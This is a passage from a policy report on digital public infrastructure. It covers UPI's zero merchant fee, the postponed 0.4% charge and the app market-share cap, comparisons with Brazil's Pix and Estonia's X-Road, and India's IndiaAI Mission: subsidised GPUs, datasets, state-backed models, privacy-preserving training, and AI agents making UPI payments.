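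MOSIP still improves a government's position. If the ministry keeps the original fingerprint images and owns the contract for each part, it can replace the matching engine, as UIDAI is doing. But if the ministry has no engineers of its own, its contractor may be the only one who understands the software, even though the licence is free.

### Who managed to change an arrangement

Among these cases, only Estonia has completely reversed its early choice about ownership. Its government was at first the sole owner of X-Road's software, then published the code and transferred development to a jointly run institute. It could do this because it owned everything it was giving up, and the main drawback was that it could no longer make decisions alone. The countries that adopted MOSIP have partly ended their dependence on suppliers. In India, the RBI could have licensed a rival to NPCI but chose not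 to.

Brazil's central bank could separate its own roles, or Congress could require it to. The American government can only impose economic costs on Brazil if the roles stay combined. So far those costs have fallen on exporters who have nothing to do with Pix. The pressure has also made Pix a matter of national pride, which probably makes it harder for a Brazilian politician to propose any change.

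None of these governments has published what it would cost to move its system to a different owner or operator. For UPI, much of the expense would fall on the 703 participants, which have all built their software around one switch. The RBI also couldn't recover the years since 2021, when a second operator might have gained experience.

Open licences are also hard to undo, which in this case protects the public. NPCI had never promised to keep UPI's specifications available, and it later withdrew them. Estonia couldn't do the same with X-Road, because anyone who has copied the code may keep using and changing that version, whatever a later government decides.

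## Free payments and the dominance of two apps

NPCI took about two months to end payment requests between individuals, a feature that no large firm had much reason to defend. Two other early choices have been much harder to change. In January 2020 the government abolished the fee that shops paid to accept UPI. Parliament has since changed the law to allow a fee and NPCI has published a rate, but as of early December 2026 shops still pay nothing. NPCI also had no limit on the size of payment apps until it announced one in November 2020. It has postponed that limit twice, and two apps still handle 77% of all UPI payments.

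### Who does the work and who earns

Suppose Meena pays for cloth with PhonePe, the largest UPI app. PhonePe isn't a bank and doesn't hold her money, so it connects to UPI through a sponsor bank. Her request and encrypted PIN go from the app to the sponsor bank, which passes them to NPCI's switch. Once the switch has exchanged messages with her bank and the shop's, the confirmation returns to her phone through the sponsor bank. The shop usually gets its printed QR code from another company, a payment gateway, which may also rent it a speaker that announces each payment.

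When a customer pays by card, the shop covers these costs through the merchant fee (MDR). The shop receives slightly less than the customer pays, and the firms that process the payment divide the difference. UPI also had a merchant fee, of up to 0.30%, until January 2020, according to IANS's *UPI sustainability* (2026).

Without the fee, each firm has to earn money elsewhere. NPCI charges banks for using its switch, and they treat the expense as a cost of keeping customers. Apps sell loans and insurance to people who open them to pay, and they also sell advertising. Gateways rent out speakers and earn fees on credit cards, which UPI also carries. In its *Important Update for UPI Merchants*, Canara Bank told shops that from June 2026 they would pay a fee on UPI payments above ₹2,000 made with credit cards on RuPay, NPCI's card network.

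### The subsidy that replaced the fee

The finance ministry told Parliament's Standing Committee on Finance that the government wanted digital payments to be cheap enough for any shop to accept. The committee's report, *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), also quotes the ministry as saying that the absence of a fee makes UPI "financially unsustainable". Since the financial year 2021–22, the ministry has paid banks and other payment firms a percentage of the value of merchant payments up to ₹2,000. The firms cover the cost of larger payments themselves.

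The subsidy totalled ₹87.3 billion over the four years to March 2025, about ₹22 billion a year. The ministry told the committee that this covered 11% of the industry's costs and 14% of what a merchant fee would have raised, so even a full fee would have covered only about 79% of the costs (11 divided by 14). For 2026–27 the government budgeted ₹20 billion, just under 10% of the industry's costs, which IANS puts at ₹207 billion. Spread over the 242 billion UPI payments of 2025–26, those costs are about 86 paise a payment, of which the subsidy covers 8.

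The cost estimate comes from the industry that would collect the fee. It includes servers and fraud systems, some of which the banks presumably also use for other business, so the true cost of UPI could be lower.

Firms also can't rely on receiving the subsidy. The ministry admitted to the committee that it had usually announced each year's scheme in the last month of that year. By 10 February 2026 it had released ₹2.7 billion of the ₹19.4 billion it then planned to spend in 2025–26. In November, payment companies told a reporter that they had received nothing for six quarters, and one executive said some firms had already included the unpaid money in their financial accounts (Business Standard's *Fintechs flag unpaid UPI incentives as MDR implementation faces delays* (2026)).

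UPI passed a billion payments a month in 2019, before the zero fee that is often credited with its success. Shops paid little even then, because the government had been refunding the fee on payments up to ₹2,000 since 2018. The ministry told the committee that growth in the number of payments would slow from 42% to 25% in 2025–26. The actual rise was about 30%, according to figures given to Parliament and reported in Outlook Money's *UPI transaction value reaches Rs 314 lakh crore in FY26*, even though firms say they have had no subsidy for that year. A better argument for a fee is that somebody must pay for security and fraud prevention, where too little spending may go unnoticed until something fails.

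### The fee that NPCI announced

The government resisted a fee for years. In 2022 the RBI asked for views on a charge that would vary with payment size, as Panda reported in *UPI charges may partially offset loss on credit card MDR*, but no charge followed. In 2025 the Payments Council of India, which represents payment firms, asked Modi for a 0.3% fee on large merchants, according to Business Standard. That August the ministry told the Lok Sabha, in a reply that TaxGuru reproduced, that it was not considering any charge.

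Its position changed within a year. The finance committee recommended a tiered fee in March 2026, and in August Parliament amended the payments law so that the government could permit charges. NPCI published the terms on 15 September, to take effect a month later. Mondal (2026), in *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000*, sets out the main ones:

- Shops pay 0.4% on payments above ₹2,000, up to a maximum of ₹300.
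- Railways, telecoms, insurance, fuel and some other categories pay a flat ₹5 on payments above ₹2,000.
- Small merchants who receive up to ₹100,000 a month through UPI codes pay nothing.
- Payments between individuals stay free, and customers pay nothing in any case.

Investments such as mutual funds would pay only 0.02%, according to The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026). The same article gives the division of the fee, with 40% for the customer's bank, 30% for the gateway, 20% for the app and 10% for the app's sponsor bank. For three payments to an ordinary shop that isn't exempt, the amounts would be:

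| | ₹1,500 | ₹3,000 | ₹100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of the payment | Not charged | ₹12 | ₹400 |
| Fee after the cap | ₹0 | ₹12 | ₹300 |
| Customer's bank | ₹0 | ₹4.80 | ₹120 |
| Gateway | ₹0 | ₹3.60 | ₹90 |
| App | ₹0 | ₹2.40 | ₹60 |
| App's sponsor bank | ₹0 | ₹1.20 | ₹30 |
| Shop receives | ₹1,500 | ₹2,988 | ₹99,700 |

The fee applies to the whole payment, not just the part above ₹2,000, so a ₹2,000 payment is free and a ₹2,001 payment costs the shop about ₹8. A shop could save ₹12 on a ₹3,000 sale by asking the customer to pay in two halves, and some shops probably would.

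The fee would affect few payments, but they are large ones. *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee* (Mondal, 2026) reports that it would apply to less than 4% of UPI payments by number and perhaps 20% by value. UPI carries about ₹315 trillion a year, so a 0.4% fee on that 20% would raise ₹252 billion a year. The real total would be lower because of the cap, the ₹5 categories and the exemption for small merchants. It could still cover a large part of the estimated costs, which the subsidy has never done.

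### Why the fee is on hold

NPCI postponed the fee on 13 October, two days before it was due to start. It said the fee would begin "immediately post Diwali", which fell on 8 November, according to a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *UPI Merchant Charges Above Rs 2,000 Deferred, New Date After Diwali* (2026). No new date had been announced by the end of November. The Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam reported on 19 November that the government and the RBI had not agreed on one.

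The payment firms say that their costs have multiplied as regulation has tightened and attackers have begun to use AI. They would rather charge shops a fee than wait for a subsidy. Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026) reports that NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, expects the fee to have little effect on the number of payments. Customers seem likely to keep paying this way, since they would see no charge, but shops could steer people who make large purchases back to cash.

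Traders object that their margins are thin. A shop that keeps 5% of each sale as profit would lose 8% of that profit on every payment charged the full 0.4%. About 20 trade leaders met the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, on 30 September, and their confederation later called the delay "timely and pragmatic". Other retailers wanted the fee withdrawn (Ramakrishnan, *UPI 0.4% MDR Charge May Be Deferred To January 2027*, 2026). Officials also discussed exempting every business with yearly turnover of up to ₹4 million (Business Standard, *Festival breather*, 2026).

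The opposition called the fee a tax that would fall on consumers. The government told banks to stop merchants from adding it to customers' bills, and Hindustan Times' *UPI fee burden won't fall on consumers, govt plans to track merchants* (2026) reported a plan to monitor merchants. Monitoring could catch a shop that adds ₹12 to a ₹3,000 bill, but it could hardly catch one that raises all its prices slightly. In that case, people paying cash would also bear part of the fee.

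Randeep Surjewala of the opposition Congress party proposed charging the dominant foreign companies an annual fee of $50–100 million instead, as Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026) reported. Walmart owns most of PhonePe, and Google owns Google Pay. Even $100 million from each would raise only about as much as the present subsidy. Surjewala's party also asked whether the government was trying to please American firms, a suggestion the finance ministry called "completely false", according to The Pioneer's *No charges for UPI users, vast majority of transactions to remain free* (2026).

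That statement also said a steering committee headed by NPCI would decide on any fee. The committee set the rate in September, but two months later one person in the industry was still "awaiting a final nod from the government". Several states hold elections in 2027, which gives ministers a reason to wait longer.

### No early limit on apps

UPI let any approved company offer an app through a sponsor bank, and NPCI set no limit on the share of payments one app could handle. This attracted companies that were better than most banks at designing apps and could afford to give users cashback. By late 2020, PhonePe and Google Pay each handled about 40% of UPI payments.

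In November 2020 NPCI ruled that no outside app could handle more than 30% of UPI payments by number, measured over the previous three months. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI extended that deadline by two years in December 2022 and by another two in December 2024, to 31 December 2026. People quoted in Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) say NPCI will probably postpone the cap again, though for a shorter time.

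| App | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% |

Smaller apps have gained market share without the cap or the fee. Google Pay is now close to the cap, but PhonePe would have to lose a third of its share to reach it.

To enforce the cap, NPCI would require any app above 30% to stop signing up new users, who would join other apps instead. Existing users could still make payments. If UPI payments grew by 25% a year and PhonePe's stayed flat, PhonePe's share would fall to 30% in a little under two years. If its existing users made 10% more payments each year, which is more realistic, it would take just over three years. With the same 10% growth, Google Pay would need about six months. If NPCI had started enforcing the cap in January 2023, both apps would probably be under the limit by now.

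The inconvenience would fall mostly on newcomers. A woman joining UPI might be unable to use the app that her whole family uses and could help her with, but she could still pay them and be paid by them from another app.

### Why people stay with two apps

Interoperability let the 1,000 traders switch apps. UPI's apps are also interoperable, but most payments still go through two of them. The traders switched because the new app's benefits outweighed the trouble of joining. UPI apps all do much the same thing and are all free, so a new one can't attract customers with a lower price. Most people therefore have no reason to switch, even if it takes only five minutes.

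The zero fee probably made this worse. If apps earned a fee on each payment, a newcomer could spend some of it on rewards for new customers. Without a fee, it has to fund rewards from its owners' money or from selling loans, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can sell more loans. The fee and the cap have therefore become linked. A person close to the discussions told Business Standard that NPCI would have found it easier to decide on the cap if the fee had already started, because smaller apps could then have reinvested their share.

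Small apps would get little of the proposed fee. Apps would share ₹20 of every ₹100 collected. If the payments that attract the fee are distributed like all the others, about ₹9 of that would go to PhonePe, ₹6.40 to Google Pay and ₹4.60 to all other apps. Singh (2026) proposes in *UPI-MDR* tying each app's share of the fee to its market share, to support smaller and Indian apps. This would use the fee to reduce market concentration, but it would pay firms different amounts for the same work.

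PhonePe denies that there is a problem. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, argues that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI, so competitors have plenty of people to recruit. Its technology chief, Rahul Chari, says the risk of one app's failure to the whole system is "a solved engineering problem", because users can switch to another app.

Nigam is right that the market is open to new firms, but Chari's argument is weaker. PhonePe carries about 370 million payments a day. If it suddenly failed, users without another app would have to install and set one up at the till, and the remaining apps and their sponsor banks would have to absorb the extra traffic within hours. A cap on market share would reduce the disruption. This is a better argument for a cap than the price of payments, since customers pay nothing however concentrated the market is.

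### How Brazil priced Pix

From the start, Brazil's central bank has generally barred banks from charging individuals to send or receive money through Pix, but has let them charge businesses. It doesn't fix the business charge, so a shop can look for a bank that charges less. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, estimated in 2022 that merchants paid an average of 0.22% of the transaction, compared with more than 1% for debit cards.

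Brazilian shops have therefore never faced a new charge for a service that had been free. Pix also reached a billion payments a month much sooner than UPI did, so a merchant charge evidently doesn't prevent rapid growth. But a charge might have put off more shopkeepers in India, where many had never accepted cards and were comparing UPI with cash, which appears to cost nothing.

Brazil also avoided depending on two outside apps. Because large institutions had to offer Pix, most people pay from the app of a bank or payment firm where they already keep money. In India, many banks let technology companies provide the apps customers use. This made UPI easier to use, but it gave those companies a position that no bank has managed to take back.

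### How much India has undone

India has tried to reverse both choices and has not yet succeeded with either. The effort to introduce a fee has gone further, with an amended law, a published rate and a start date that has passed, but a shop that takes ₹3,000 through UPI today still receives ₹3,000. The cap has existed on paper for six years without restricting any app. The two leading apps have lost some of their share since 2024 because of competitors, not the cap.

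Only Parliament could remove the legal ban on charging, and it did so within days of the government's request. NPCI's committee sets the rate, but ministers effectively control when it takes effect. NPCI can enforce the 30% cap without a new law, because its circular already makes both the app and its sponsor bank responsible for staying under it. But it has no reason to upset several hundred million users and two of the companies that bring in most of its traffic.

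Keeping payments free costs an estimated ₹207 billion a year. The government covers about ₹20 billion of that when it pays, and banks and payment firms cover the rest. Charging would move up to ₹252 billion a year onto shops and, through prices, onto their customers. No comparable estimate exists for the cap. It would mainly hurt people who can't join the app they want, and PhonePe and Google Pay, which would lose whatever they would have earned from those people.

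The government can introduce a fee whenever it chooses, but it can't restore the expectations of 2019, when some shops still knew UPI as a paid service. Millions more have since joined on the understanding that it was free. Firms that might have built competing apps if payments had earned them money are also hard to bring back, because they invested elsewhere. Even a strictly enforced market-share cap would leave PhonePe with every user it had signed up before enforcement began.

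## The choices now being made in public AI infrastructure

Through the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government is setting the price of another shared service, the computing power that start-ups and researchers need to build AI. The cabinet approved the five-year programme in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion. The Mission also pays for models and a national library of datasets, and officials want the resulting services to run on Aadhaar, UPI and the rest of the India Stack.

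### Computing power

The state owns few of the computers. Private companies offer time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and IndiaAI, the IT ministry division that runs the Mission, lists their offers on a portal. According to NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division, companies bid to supply each type of chip, the lowest bid sets the price, and other bidders can also become suppliers if they match it.

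The Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists winning bids of ₹153 an hour for one Nvidia H100 and ₹57.60 for Intel's weaker Gaudi 2. After three rounds of bidding, the average was about ₹115 an hour. The government pays up to 40% for most users, which can lower their price to about ₹69, close to the ₹65 that officials usually quote.

Bidding by narrow category produces some odd prices. Eight 40-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chips cost ₹3,176 an hour from one company, while eight 80-gigabyte A100s cost ₹1,087 from another. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* still listed the higher price in March 2026, ten months later.

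Researchers, students, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies can apply to IndiaAI for GPU time. They log in, prove they are eligible and submit a proposal with a draft bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run eight chips for 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month. IndiaAI says allocation depends on eligibility, the hours requested and whether the applicant wants a subsidy. These criteria leave the committee wide discretion over the projects that need the most chips.

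Demand has been weaker than the government expected. By August 2026 it had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The portal's 38,000 GPUs could supply that in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the largest model builders, since news reports in 2025 said one of them, Sarvam, would get 4,096 GPUs for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Even with Sarvam's hours added, the total would keep the portal's GPUs busy for only a month.

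Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that a senior official admitted in October that there was "not enough uptake". The government is likely to encourage the companies to sell spare GPU time abroad at commercial rates. Under new terms for the next 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it as people apply.

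This moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state. If the government bought every hour of those five years, it would have 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times what it had approved by August. At the average price of ₹115 an hour, they would cost about ₹50 billion, or half the Mission's budget. The contracts may well cover fewer hours, but the state will still have paid in advance for chips that lose value quickly.

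Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the subsidy itself. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while good data in Indian languages does not appear unless somebody pays for it. He cites an analysis that puts computing at over 40% of the Mission's money. The economist Chidambaran G. Iyer takes nearly the opposite view in Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*. He calls computing the binding constraint and wants the state to concentrate it on models that meet public needs rather than spread it among projects chasing subsidies. The weak uptake supports Sahdev's view as far as ordinary users are concerned. Iyer may still be right about the few teams that train large models, since they need thousands of chips at once.

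All these chips come from foreign designers. Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up more than three-quarters of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, and the rest came from companies such as AMD and Intel. According to Digital India, a government site, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The government is also building a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses, which would reduce its dependence on private data centres but not on chip makers.

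### Data and languages

AIKosh is the Mission's shared library of datasets and models. It held 367 datasets in May 2025 and 7,541 in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. People used it little for its size. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or between four and five for each dataset or model then available.

Jain (2025), in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, explains that contributors to AIKosh give permission for access to their data and keep control over how others use it, so a dataset there isn't necessarily open. This makes it easier to persuade a hospital or a ministry to take part, but it lets a public body refuse a researcher whose questions are unwelcome. The state of Telangana has its own exchange, where developers can work with datasets without moving the raw records to a central store.

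Bhashini, the government's language programme, collects speech and text in Indian languages and hosts models that transcribe, translate and read text aloud. Jain counts more than 350 models covering at least 17 languages, while the constitution lists 22. The gap matters most for people who can't read Hindi or English well, since they may only be able to use a spoken service.

EkStep, a foundation that Nandan Nilekani co-founded, has helped build several such services. In StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*, its director David Menezes described MahaVISTAAR, which answers farmers' questions in Maharashtra. It began as a smartphone app with a few hundred queries a day, and received about 10,000 a day after EkStep and the state turned it into a helpline that works on basic phones. The answers draw on government-authorised data, so farmers know whom to complain to if one is wrong. A similar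 service for Amul, the dairy cooperative, took three weeks to build instead of nine months, because Amul's records were already in good order and the team could reuse the earlier design. This is some evidence for Sahdev's view that data matters more than chips, though it comes from the services' builders.

### State-backed models

By April 2025, the government had received 506 proposals for Indian models. It chose Sarvam, a start-up, to build a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It then picked three more companies, and by July 2026 it had identified 20 proposals for support. That month, the minister told Parliament about Sarvam's finished models, which have 30 and 105 billion parameters, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

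Official documents and news reports disagree about how much of the companies' computing costs the government covers. A government committee wrote in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the first four companies would get support for up to 25% of these costs, 40% of it as a grant and 60% in return for shares. Jain repeated those terms a month later for eight companies. But Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme who said the state covers the whole computing cost of such models and 40% of the cost of other uses. According to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government will acquire 1–2% of Sarvam through instruments tied to its computing subsidy. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at the $1.5 billion valuation in that article.

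Licences vary as well. When the government announced the first four winners, it called the planned models from Sarvam and Soket open source but did not use the term for those from Gnani and Gan. Sarvam has since published the parameters of its two models under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change them. Like X-Road's published code, they can't be recalled. But outsiders still can't check the training data, because it can't be worked out from the parameters alone.

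In November 2026 Sarvam said it would also run other developers' openly available models, some of them Chinese, for its customers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that it is fair to ask whether a subsidised company should do this. They think the larger failure is that the state picked a few companies without creating the suppliers and customers an industry needs. Their explanation is convincing, since a company will sell whatever its customers want to buy. If the government wanted its own models to have priority, it needed to say so in the grant terms.

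### Rules without a new law

The IT ministry appointed the committee in July 2025 and published its guidelines that November. The committee concluded that India doesn't need a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws on data protection, consumers and crime cover many of the risks. Regulators in each sector would enforce those laws, and companies would adopt voluntary commitments that the state might later make compulsory. A small group of officials would coordinate policy, with technical help from an AI Safety Institute.

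Part of this plan relies on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, but most duties under the Act start only in May 2027. The committee wrote that the Act governs companies that train models on personal data without consent. It left difficult questions about the Act to others, including whether a rule that ties data to a stated purpose can work for a model with thousands of uses, and how far companies may rely on the exemption for personal data that people have made public themselves.

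The committee wants to connect AI to existing digital public infrastructure, and to write legal requirements into software wherever possible, an approach it calls "techno-legal". Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* observes that few other countries treat AI as an extension of their identity and payment systems, and suggests that India may be playing to its strength, given the doubts about whether it can build competitive AI.

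Jain's December 2025 paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, which isn't official policy, is more cautious about the same idea. Jain describes "DPI for AI" as a set of separate parts that the state should add in stages, beginning with directories, common descriptions of datasets and rules for requesting access. Shared data systems and a way to trade computing time would come later. He also warns that a badly designed access layer could become a new bottleneck that shuts out small institutions.

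### Training on personal data

One Indian proposal would let companies train models on bank or medical records without seeing them. iSPIRT, the volunteer group that developed much of the India Stack, calls it DEPA for Training. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) was first used in the Account Aggregator framework, in which customers consent to each transfer of their data.

Suppose Meena's bank and two others want to help a developer train a model that predicts which borrowers will default. In the design that iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* describes, the process would work roughly like this:

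1. Each bank removes names and account numbers from its records and encrypts them.
2. The banks and the developer sign an electronic contract that sets the purpose, the payment and a limit on the loss of privacy.
3. The developer's training program goes into a clean room, a sealed area of a computer that another company operates.
4. The hardware produces a signed report of what is running inside. The clean room can decrypt the banks' records only if the security checks succeed and the contract's conditions are met.
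5. The program combines the three sets of records and trains the model, adding random noise as it goes.
6. The model leaves the clean room in a form that only the developer can decrypt. Auditors get the logs, and the records stay inside.

The clean room relies on a feature of some modern processors. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) explains that this feature lets customers use a cloud company's computers without trusting the company's software, including its operating system. Customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

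Sealing the room doesn't stop the finished model from revealing something about Meena, because models sometimes memorise their training data. The noise in step 5 deals with this through a method called differential privacy. Its strength depends on a number called the privacy budget, written ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.72. (Practical versions also allow a very small chance that the guarantee fails.)

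If training without Meena's record had a 1% chance of producing a model with some telltale feature, adding her record could raise that chance to 2.7% when ε is 1, and to 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 10, the formula gives more than 100%, so there is no guarantee in this case. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* reports that values of ε below 1 are generally safe under American government guidance, while many real systems use values between 1 and 10. Some experiments suggest that a value of 3 still gives useful protection against attackers trying to find out whether a person's record was in the training data.

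Each round of training uses up some of the privacy budget, and training has to stop when none is left. Software in the clean room can enforce this limit, but the contract sets the budget, and both parties have reasons to set it high because a larger budget allows less noise, which makes a better model. If a bank gave five developers the same records with a budget of 2 each, the combined privacy loss could reach 10 even though every contract looked reasonable. Somebody therefore has to keep one running total for each dataset.

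It isn't clear who would do that. iSPIRT expects organisations called data collaboratives to sign up the banks, collect the developers' payments and answer for compliance. Most would probably be businesses, so they would earn more as more training took place. A self-regulatory body would set rules above them, but iSPIRT's *Open House on DPI for AI #4* acknowledges that this body is "not fully fleshed out". India's data protection law sets no maximum value for ε.

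Meena doesn't appear in any of the six steps. Officials describe DEPA as sharing data by permission, but iSPIRT's volunteers write that seeking consent for training on millions of records is "neither practical nor effective". In their example, three drug companies combine data from patients who had each consented only to one company's trial. Many of these patients could not be contacted again, and the contract and the noise take the place of their agreement.

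There is a case for this, since people tire of consent requests, and a model that predicts how patients respond to a treatment could help many of them. But Meena gave her bank these records to have an account, not to train somebody's model. The legal argument for proceeding without her consent is that the data protection law covers only identifiable people, and the banks have removed the names. iSPIRT acknowledges that others can often reverse such anonymisation by combining datasets, which undermines that argument. A court would have to decide whether the added noise is enough to put the process outside the law's scope.

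iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* page, which hosts the code, warns against using it in production, and the demonstration requires an account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The examples cover Covid data, brain scans and credit risk, and support for adapting large language models is planned. The governance guidelines note that the privacy methods can make models less accurate, and that DEPA covers little of what happens after training.

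A related design looks more promising for ordinary lending. In iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing*, a customer's records would go into a clean room, where the lender's program would assess the loan. The lender wouldn't need its own copy of Meena's statements.

### What withdrawing consent leaves behind

Even if a developer did ask Meena first, she couldn't fully withdraw her consent later. For example, if a bank published the average balance of 1,000 customers and Meena then withdrew her consent, deleting her record wouldn't change the published average. The bank could correct it, though, by multiplying the average by 1,000, subtracting her balance and dividing by 999.

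Nobody can do that subtraction with a trained model. Training goes through the records in small batches and slightly adjusts millions or billions of parameters each time. Each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so Meena's record affected how the model learned from everybody after her. No parameter corresponds to her record alone, and nobody can work out exactly what the parameters would have been without it.

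The certain remedy is to retrain the model without her record. At the average bid price, repeating six months of work on 4,096 chips would cost about ₹2 billion, so no developer will do it for one person. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes dividing the data among several smaller models and combining their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. This is much cheaper, but it can reduce accuracy, and a developer has to plan for it before training starts. Others try to adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record, but it is hard to verify that this has worked.

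A small privacy budget helps because it limits how much Meena's record could have affected the model. She doesn't get that protection if the developer set a large budget, and nobody can recall the copies once a model's parameters are public.

### AI services that run on older systems

In October 2025 NPCI, OpenAI and the payment firm Razorpay announced a pilot in which people shop through ChatGPT and pay with UPI. Meena might ask it to order thread every month and keep the cost under ₹500. The software chooses a seller and starts the payment. The pilot relies on two existing UPI features. Reserve Pay lets her enter her PIN once to set aside money for a shop, which can then take several payments from it. UPI Circle lets one person make payments from another's account, up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month. NPCI designed it for people such as relatives without accounts of their own.

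When Meena pays in a shop, her PIN shows that she agreed to that payment, but when an agent pays for her, it shows only that she agreed to a limit. If the software misunderstands her and buys the wrong thread for months, her bank will have a valid authorisation for every payment. NPCI, the banks, the shop and the AI company could each say that its own part worked. The pilot's two banks were Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank, which regulators had fined over accounts that customers didn't know they had.

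Aadhaar is part of the chain too. That same month NPCI began letting people set their UPI PIN with an Aadhaar face check. A person could then prove her identity with her face, set a PIN, and use it to reserve money for software to spend. A mistake or fraud at the first step would affect all the later ones. Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, found a similar pattern in government AI in Estonia, Singapore, India and Britain, where weaknesses in the basic systems often limited the services built on them.

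Other dependencies are easier to miss. People sign in to the Mission's computing portal through DigiLocker or one of two other government logins. The government planned Bharat-VISTAAR, a national helpline, as an extension of services like MahaVISTAAR. It is meant to draw on AgriStack, a set of farm databases whose farmer IDs are linked to Aadhaar. Answering a question about cotton pests doesn't require these databases, but a tenant farmer who asks whether he qualifies for a payment could get a wrong answer if the land records name only the owner.

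### What India has fixed and what it can still change

| Layer | Already fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Foreign chips, mostly in private data centres | Who gets large allocations, and what the state does with hours it can't use |
| AIKosh | Contributors control access | Whether datasets made with public money must be open |
| Bhashini | The state runs the shared language service | Which languages come next, and who pays as use grows |
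| Models | Sarvam's published parameters; state shares in funded companies | Licences for the other models, and what companies owe the public |
| Training on personal data | Nothing in law or in regular use | Whether people must consent, and who limits the privacy budget |
| Payments by agents | UPI's single switch and its rules on delegation | Who pays for an agent's mistakes |
| Law | No separate AI act for now | How the data protection law applies to models from May 2027 |

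The five-year purchase of GPU time will move from the right-hand column to the left once the government signs the contracts. The choice about training on personal data is still almost entirely open, although iSPIRT's code already assumes one answer on consent.

### Switzerland, the European Union and Brazil

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre built the model Apertus and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Like Sarvam, they published the parameters under the Apache licence. They also published the training code, the methods for rebuilding the training data and copies of the model from different stages of training, so other researchers can check how it was made.

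The Swiss developers also had to handle objections to the use of people's data. They left out websites whose owners had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and applied those requests to pages collected earlier. For personal data, they said they would publish a file that reflects deletion requests, and they advise everyone who runs the model to download it every six months. The file filters the model's output without changing its parameters. It works only if each user installs it, but it is a more honest response to deletion requests than promising to remove someone from the model.

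The European Union has concentrated on computers. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use them. The EU and the participating countries share the cost, and start-ups and small firms can use the machines free for research and innovation. Larger requests face a more demanding review, much as in India. The EU also plans to build "gigafactories" with private investors, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, which would bring its approach closer to India's. Unlike India, the EU passed a general AI law in 2024, before most of these centres opened.

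Brazil's AI plan, announced in July 2024, is worth about R$23 billion up to 2028. It includes a supercomputer that the government wanted to rank among the world's five most powerful, models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese, and a cloud for government data that state-owned companies would run. The cloud would be publicly owned, like Pix, but about 60% of the money is for innovation in private business, so most of the spending is industrial policy.

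| | India | Switzerland | European Union | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the computers | Mostly private companies | A public research centre | The EU and its members, with private partners planned | Public bodies, under the plan |
| Cost to users | About ₹65 a GPU-hour | Not sold as a general service | Free for eligible small firms | Varies by programme |
| Models | Companies build them; licences vary | Public institutions; fully open | Many funded projects | Portuguese-language models planned |

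India's approach gave start-ups access quickly because the government could list chips that companies already had or could buy. Public ownership takes longer and makes the state responsible for machines that soon become outdated, but the state can reassign them when its priorities change. All four depend on the same few chip designers.

### Whether the infrastructure is public

Jain wants India to treat data, computing power and models as digital public goods. The term usually refers to open software, data and content that meet a standard set by the Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body. No AI system has yet been recognised as a digital public good, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study funded by the Asian Development Bank.

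The researchers surveyed 37 people from universities, UN bodies, companies and civil society, interviewed others and held a workshop. They concluded that openness is a matter of degree, since an AI system includes data and parameters as well as code, and publishing all of it could help people misuse it. They recommend an existing scale for grading how open a model is. They also want a named party responsible for each part of a system, a way for people to seek redress, public access to computing power, and more data in local languages. They would make funding depend on regular reports of results as well as the original certificate. A survey of 37 specialists can't show what the public wants, but the study is useful because it distinguishes a freely licensed system from one that people can afford to run.

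By that measure, India is doing well on price but less well on redress. Its AI governance guidelines recommend that every organisation using AI set up a way for people to complain, but for now they rely largely on voluntary action.

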